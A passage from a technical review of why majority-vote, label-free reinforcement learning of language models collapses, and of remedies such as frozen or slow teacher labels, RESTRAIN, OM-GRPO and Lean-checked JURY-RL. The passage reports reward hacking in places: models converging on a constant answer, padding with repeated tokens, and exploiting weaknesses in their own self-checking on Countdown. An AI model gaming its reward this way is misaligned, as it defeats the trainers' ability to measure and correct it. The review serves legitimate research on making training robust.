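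Under the batch-level account, Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail when training revisits the same problems until errors on them accumulate, but 600 visits did not cause that failure here. A likely reason is that a wrong vote stops causing updates once the rollouts are unanimous, which happens early when there are few problems.

The boundary between 128 and 512 problems comes from one model and one set of settings. Rahman and colleagues saw a collapse on 1,024 science problems, which fits this boundary. But the SRT run on the 919 older AIME problems stayed stable for nearly as long as He and colleagues' runs lasted. The boundary probably depends on the strength of the starting model and the difficulty of the problems.

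## Which remedies delay or prevent the collapse

### Choosing the model and the problems

A stronger starting model postpones the collapse. He et al. call the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1% the Model Collapse Step, and propose it as a quick way to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary training with gold rewards. The usual predictor, which needs no training, is the difference between how often a model solves a problem at least once in 256 attempts and how often it solves one in a single attempt. The gains below are in percentage points on AIME 2024.

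| Model | Model Collapse Step | Gain from gold rewards | Gain from 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 0.4 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 4.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.1 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.1 | 56.7 |

Apart from one tie, the Model Collapse Step ranks the models in the order of their gains from gold rewards. The 256-attempt measure ranks Qwen2.5-7B first, although Qwen3-8B-Base gained more than twice as much from them. With settings that speed up the collapse, finding the step takes 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for a standard training run.

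He and colleagues describe the measure as label-free, but measuring reward accuracy requires correct answers. The evidence is also thin, because five of the seven models come from one family and the test has only 30 problems. The more important result for anyone planning to train on votes is that all seven models collapsed, so using a strong model only delays collapse.

Training on easier problems also helps. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems. They selected these either by the base model's pass rate, which requires knowing the correct answers, or by the share of its rollouts that gave the majority answer, which can be computed without them. With either selection, accuracy held up for three passes and reached about the level of gold-reward training on all of DAPO. Qwen3-14B-Base was also stable on these problems, even though the researchers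 had selected them using the 7B model.

Three passes through a third of the problems take about 1,090 steps, the same as one pass through all of them. Accuracy on the full set fell well before that many steps, but the researchers warn that longer training on the easy problems could still end in collapse. They suspect that a pseudo-reward near 0.9 leaves the model little to learn from, so the easy problems may have slowed the collapse without removing its cause. Votes on easy problems are also right more often, which would protect against collapse for longer. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct. Selecting easy problems also leaves out the hard ones for which labels are most difficult to obtain.

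Selecting easy problems did less well in an outside test. In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 DAPO problems and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics and science tests. The model started at 38.0% and reached 51.4% with gold rewards, 42.2% with plain voting and 42.8% with voting on easy problems. Voting on easy problems thus gave about 36% of the improvement from gold rewards. The group was testing a rival method, so it had less reason to get the best out of this one.

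### Tuning the run and stopping it early

A sweep by He and colleagues showed that tuning the training settings can postpone the collapse but does not reliably prevent it. The mini-batch size and the number of rollouts mattered considerably, and the collapse came earlier with a mini-batch size of 1 or with 32 rollouts per problem.

Rewarding the model's confidence instead of agreement among its answers only changed how training failed. Rewarding high-probability responses tended to make them very short, and rewarding low entropy often led the model to pad its text with repeated tokens.

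A practitioner can instead save checkpoints and keep the best one. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, kept the correct answers for them, and tracked accuracy on them during training. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every held-out set, so the checkpoint chosen with these problems was also close to the best on the competition tests.

Early stopping only preserves the gains made before the collapse, which on DAPO leaves the model well short of what gold rewards achieve. It also gives up part of the original aim, because somebody has to solve the held-out problems. Labelling 174 problems takes far less work than labelling 17,398. But if nobody can solve the training problems, the held-out ones will have to be easier, and accuracy on them might peak at a different time.

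Practitioners could instead use the label-free warning signs to decide when to stop training. But these signs appear only around the time of the collapse, so practitioners would have to go back to an earlier checkpoint without knowing which one was best.

### Taking labels from a frozen or slower model

Another approach is to stop the model's new errors from changing its labels. Shafayat and colleagues had the base model vote on every problem before training and kept the results as fixed labels. A model that answers 1 to every problem then earns a reward only where the stored label is 1. Training became much more stable, and the model reached accuracy comparable to SRT's, so repeating the vote during training may add little.

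*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* gives a reason to doubt frozen labels. At step 20 of a majority-vote run on Qwen3-4B-Base, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the model's responses with the base model's votes. These votes were correct on 33% of problems, close to the 35% for the current model's votes, but the resulting update delivered only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for current votes. Its misdirected part was also larger, at 0.29 of the gold update's size instead of 0.24. The frozen-label update was therefore about 25 degrees from the gold direction, and the current-vote update about 14 degrees.

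The two findings are compatible. Wilson and colleagues measured one step of one run. An update that is too small but points in roughly the right direction acts like a lower learning rate, and AdamW, the optimizer in the SRT experiments, offsets much of a steady reduction by rescaling updates according to their recent size. Frozen labels could therefore lose signal at every step and still match SRT over a whole run, especially once SRT's own labels deteriorate.

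Frozen labels never improve, which limits what the model can learn from them. In the test by Yu and colleagues, training on them gave an average accuracy of 43.1%, slightly above plain voting and far below gold rewards.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, let the labels improve slowly. A second copy of the model, the teacher, votes on each problem, and the model in training, the student, earns a reward for matching the result. After each step, the teacher's parameters move slightly towards the student's:

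$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{student}}.$$

$\alpha$ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. At 0.99 the teacher is roughly an average of the student over the last 100 steps, while at 0.9999 it barely changes within a run of a few hundred steps. A new error by the student therefore affects the labels later and more weakly. The method needs a second set of rollouts from the teacher for every problem.

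Training with the slow teacher was stable on both MATH and DAPO for about 300 steps of 128 problems each, while training with plain voting collapsed on both. The table shows the percentage of correct responses from Qwen3-8B-Base after training on DAPO.

| Test | Before | Plain vote | Frozen teacher | Slow teacher | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 27.8 | 91.7 | 88.4 | 94.0 | 87.2 |
| MATH-500 | 72.4 | 78.6 | 78.0 | 80.6 | 86.6 |
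| AMC | 20.9 | 50.0 | 51.7 | 54.4 | 61.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.8 | 11.3 | 15.9 | 16.4 | 24.6 |

The slow teacher did better than the frozen one on all four tests, though the difference on AIME was negligible. It beat gold rewards on the easy GSM8K problems but trailed them by six to eight points on the other three tests.

Zhang and colleagues also tried having a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rephrase each question, then using the vote on each version as the label for the other. Training was stable on MATH but still collapsed on DAPO. Rephrasing can expose an answer that depends on the exact wording, but a model that answers 1 to everything will give the same answer to both versions. When Ye and colleagues extended training on MATH to ten passes, the rephrasing method degenerated on that dataset too.

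### Limiting what the majority can reinforce

RESTRAIN, the method of Yu and colleagues, keeps the current votes but reduces the influence of uncertain ones. It treats every distinct answer as a possible label and gives answer $j$ the weight

$$w_j = \frac{g(f_j)}{\sum_\ell g(f_\ell)},$$

where $f_j$ is the answer's share of the rollouts and $g$ is a function that rises with that share. If two answers compete, their updates pull in opposite directions, so a narrow majority moves the model less than a clear one. If no answer occurs at least three times in 16 rollouts, the method treats all of them as wrong and makes each one less probable. Each problem also has a fixed weight that reflects how consistently the starting model answered it, so growing agreement during training cannot increase that weight.

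On Qwen3-4B-Base, RESTRAIN averaged 51.0% over the six tests, 0.4 points below gold rewards. The near-tie depends on the two science tests. On MMLU-STEM, a multiple-choice test, RESTRAIN scored 80.9% against 73.7% for gold rewards, but on the four mathematics tests it averaged 46.1% against 49.0%. On OctoThinker-8B, a reasoning model built from Llama 3.1, RESTRAIN averaged 35.8% over the six tests, compared with 39.6% for gold rewards and 30.6% for plain voting.

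Plain voting collapsed after about 50 steps on Qwen3-4B-Base, while RESTRAIN remained stable in a comparison that ran to 1,600 steps. When Yu and colleagues used only the majority answer as a label and kept the other two changes, the collapse returned and average accuracy fell to 37.5%, below the starting model's. Removing the penalty for weak agreement gave an average accuracy of 42.1%, about the same as plain voting. Accuracy also dropped when they changed the threshold from three matching answers to two or five, or doubled the penalty. Finding good values for the threshold and penalty probably takes some labelled problems.

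A constant answer still avoids every penalty in RESTRAIN because it produces perfect agreement. The method makes the model less likely to converge on such an answer, but the answer would still earn reward.

The same is true of OM-GRPO, in which Ye and colleagues block the most direct way for the model to learn a constant answer. Training updates exclude the answer tokens inside the box, so the reward acts only on the reasoning and the formatting. The reward is the share of rollouts that gave the same answer, instead of 1 or 0, plus a bonus for an answer in the right format.

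To estimate that share more reliably, the program prompts the model with pairs of its own solutions for only a final answer. Eight rollouts form 56 ordered pairs, which raises the number of votes from 8 to 64 with little extra computation. Sampling 64 full solutions instead took more than three times as long and gave a slightly lower average accuracy.

Over nine benchmarks, OM-GRPO came within 0.7 percentage points of gold rewards on all three models:

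| Model | Plain vote | OM-GRPO | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.6 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.9 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

As with RESTRAIN, the gap from gold-reward training is larger on hard mathematics than on average. Qwen2.5-7B solved 14.2% of AIME 2024 problems after OM-GRPO, about four percentage points below its result with gold rewards.

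OM-GRPO, which masks the gradient on the answer tokens, stayed stable for ten passes through MATH, nearly 600 steps of 128 problems. The collapse returned when the researchers removed the mask. When they let through a quarter of the normal gradient on those tokens, training remained stable. At half, accuracy declined gradually, and at three quarters, it collapsed quickly. This is good evidence that updates to the answer tokens drive the collapse.

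The mask covers only the boxed answer, but models often also state their answer in the preceding text, where a constant answer could in principle develop. Ye and colleagues looked for signs that the reasoning was becoming uniform and found none, but these runs used MATH and models of at most seven billion parameters. A long run on DAPO would be a harder test.

### Checking answers outside the vote

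JURY-RL, by Chen and colleagues, uses the vote only to choose a candidate answer. A separate system then tries to prove that answer correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. If it succeeds, rollouts with that answer receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0. Giving the same answer to every problem is no longer a good strategy, because Lean should reject that answer on most problems.

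If the system finds no proof, the method penalises the majority and spreads a small reward over the other answers. Let $\alpha$ be the majority's share of the rollouts. The fallback rewards are then

$$r_{\text{majority}} = -c\,\alpha(1-\alpha), \qquad r_i = \alpha(z_i - \bar z) + c\,\alpha^2 \ \text{ for the others}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the share of the other minority rollouts that gave the same answer as rollout $i$, $\bar z$ is the average of these shares, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the earlier example, 20 of 32 rollouts wrongly answered 12, 8 correctly answered 15, and 4 gave other answers. If those 4 answers all differ and $c = 1$, the rewards are −0.23 for 12, +0.52 for 15 and +0.13 for each of the other answers. The update favours the correct answer, which plain voting would have suppressed.

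The fallback can also penalize a correct majority, because translating the problem into Lean and then finding a proof can each fail even when the answer is right. If all rollouts agree, $\alpha$ is 1 and every fallback reward is zero, so the method can counter a false consensus only while some rollouts still disagree.

Chen and colleagues tested JURY-RL on three models of up to seven billion parameters. They found that it trained more stably than other label-free methods and about matched gold rewards in single-response accuracy. Models trained with it were also more likely than those trained with gold rewards to solve a problem at least once in several attempts. JURY-RL doesn't require reference answers, but it does require a capable prover and problems that can be expressed in Lean.

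Ordinary software can provide a simpler check, for example by recomputing an answer. Wilson and colleagues list *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* by Liao and colleagues (2026) among the responses to mistaken consensus. But if the model writes the checking program, a misreading of the problem could affect both the answer and the check. A learned judge may offer even less protection. When Ye and colleagues tried reward models that score the reasoning, training collapsed quickly.

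A model can also check its own work if checking is much easier than solving. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles, and each model judged whether its own solutions were correct. Reward accuracy fell at around step 200, when the model was exploiting weaknesses in its own checking, then recovered and stayed above 50%. The true success rate kept rising, and over 500 to 600 steps both models did better than with an entropy-based reward.

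He et al. did not compare self-verification with majority voting in this experiment. Countdown is also an unusually favourable case, since a few lines of code could check the expressions perfectly. Few competition problems can be checked so easily, so the result is weak evidence about whether self-verification would prevent collapse on DAPO.

### Requirements and results

| Remedy | Requirement | Longest run or extent of testing | Result |
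|---|---|---|---|
| Strong starting model | Trial runs, with labels to measure reward accuracy | Seven models | All collapsed, between steps 34 and 383 |
| Easy problems | Pass rates or vote shares from the base model | About 1,090 steps of 16 problems | No collapse, but small gains in an outside test |
| Better settings | Repeated trial runs | About 1,000 steps | Nearly all settings degraded |
| Early stopping | Labels for about 174 problems | One pass through DAPO | Kept roughly the peak accuracy |
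| Frozen labels | One vote per problem before training | Three models, two research groups | More stable; similar to or slightly better than plain voting |
| Slow teacher | A second set of rollouts | About 300 steps of 128 problems | Stable; six to eight points below gold on harder mathematics |
| Rephrased questions | A model to reword them | Ten passes through MATH | Collapsed on DAPO; degenerated late on MATH |
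| RESTRAIN | Careful choice of threshold and penalty | Comparison extending to 1,600 steps | Stable; about three points below gold on mathematics |
| OM-GRPO | An answer span that a program can locate | Nearly 600 steps of 128 problems | Stable on MATH; average within 0.7 points of gold |
| JURY-RL | Problems that Lean can express, and a prover | Three models | More stable than other label-free methods; close to gold |
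| Self-verification | A task with easy checks | About 600 steps | Sustained improvement on Countdown |
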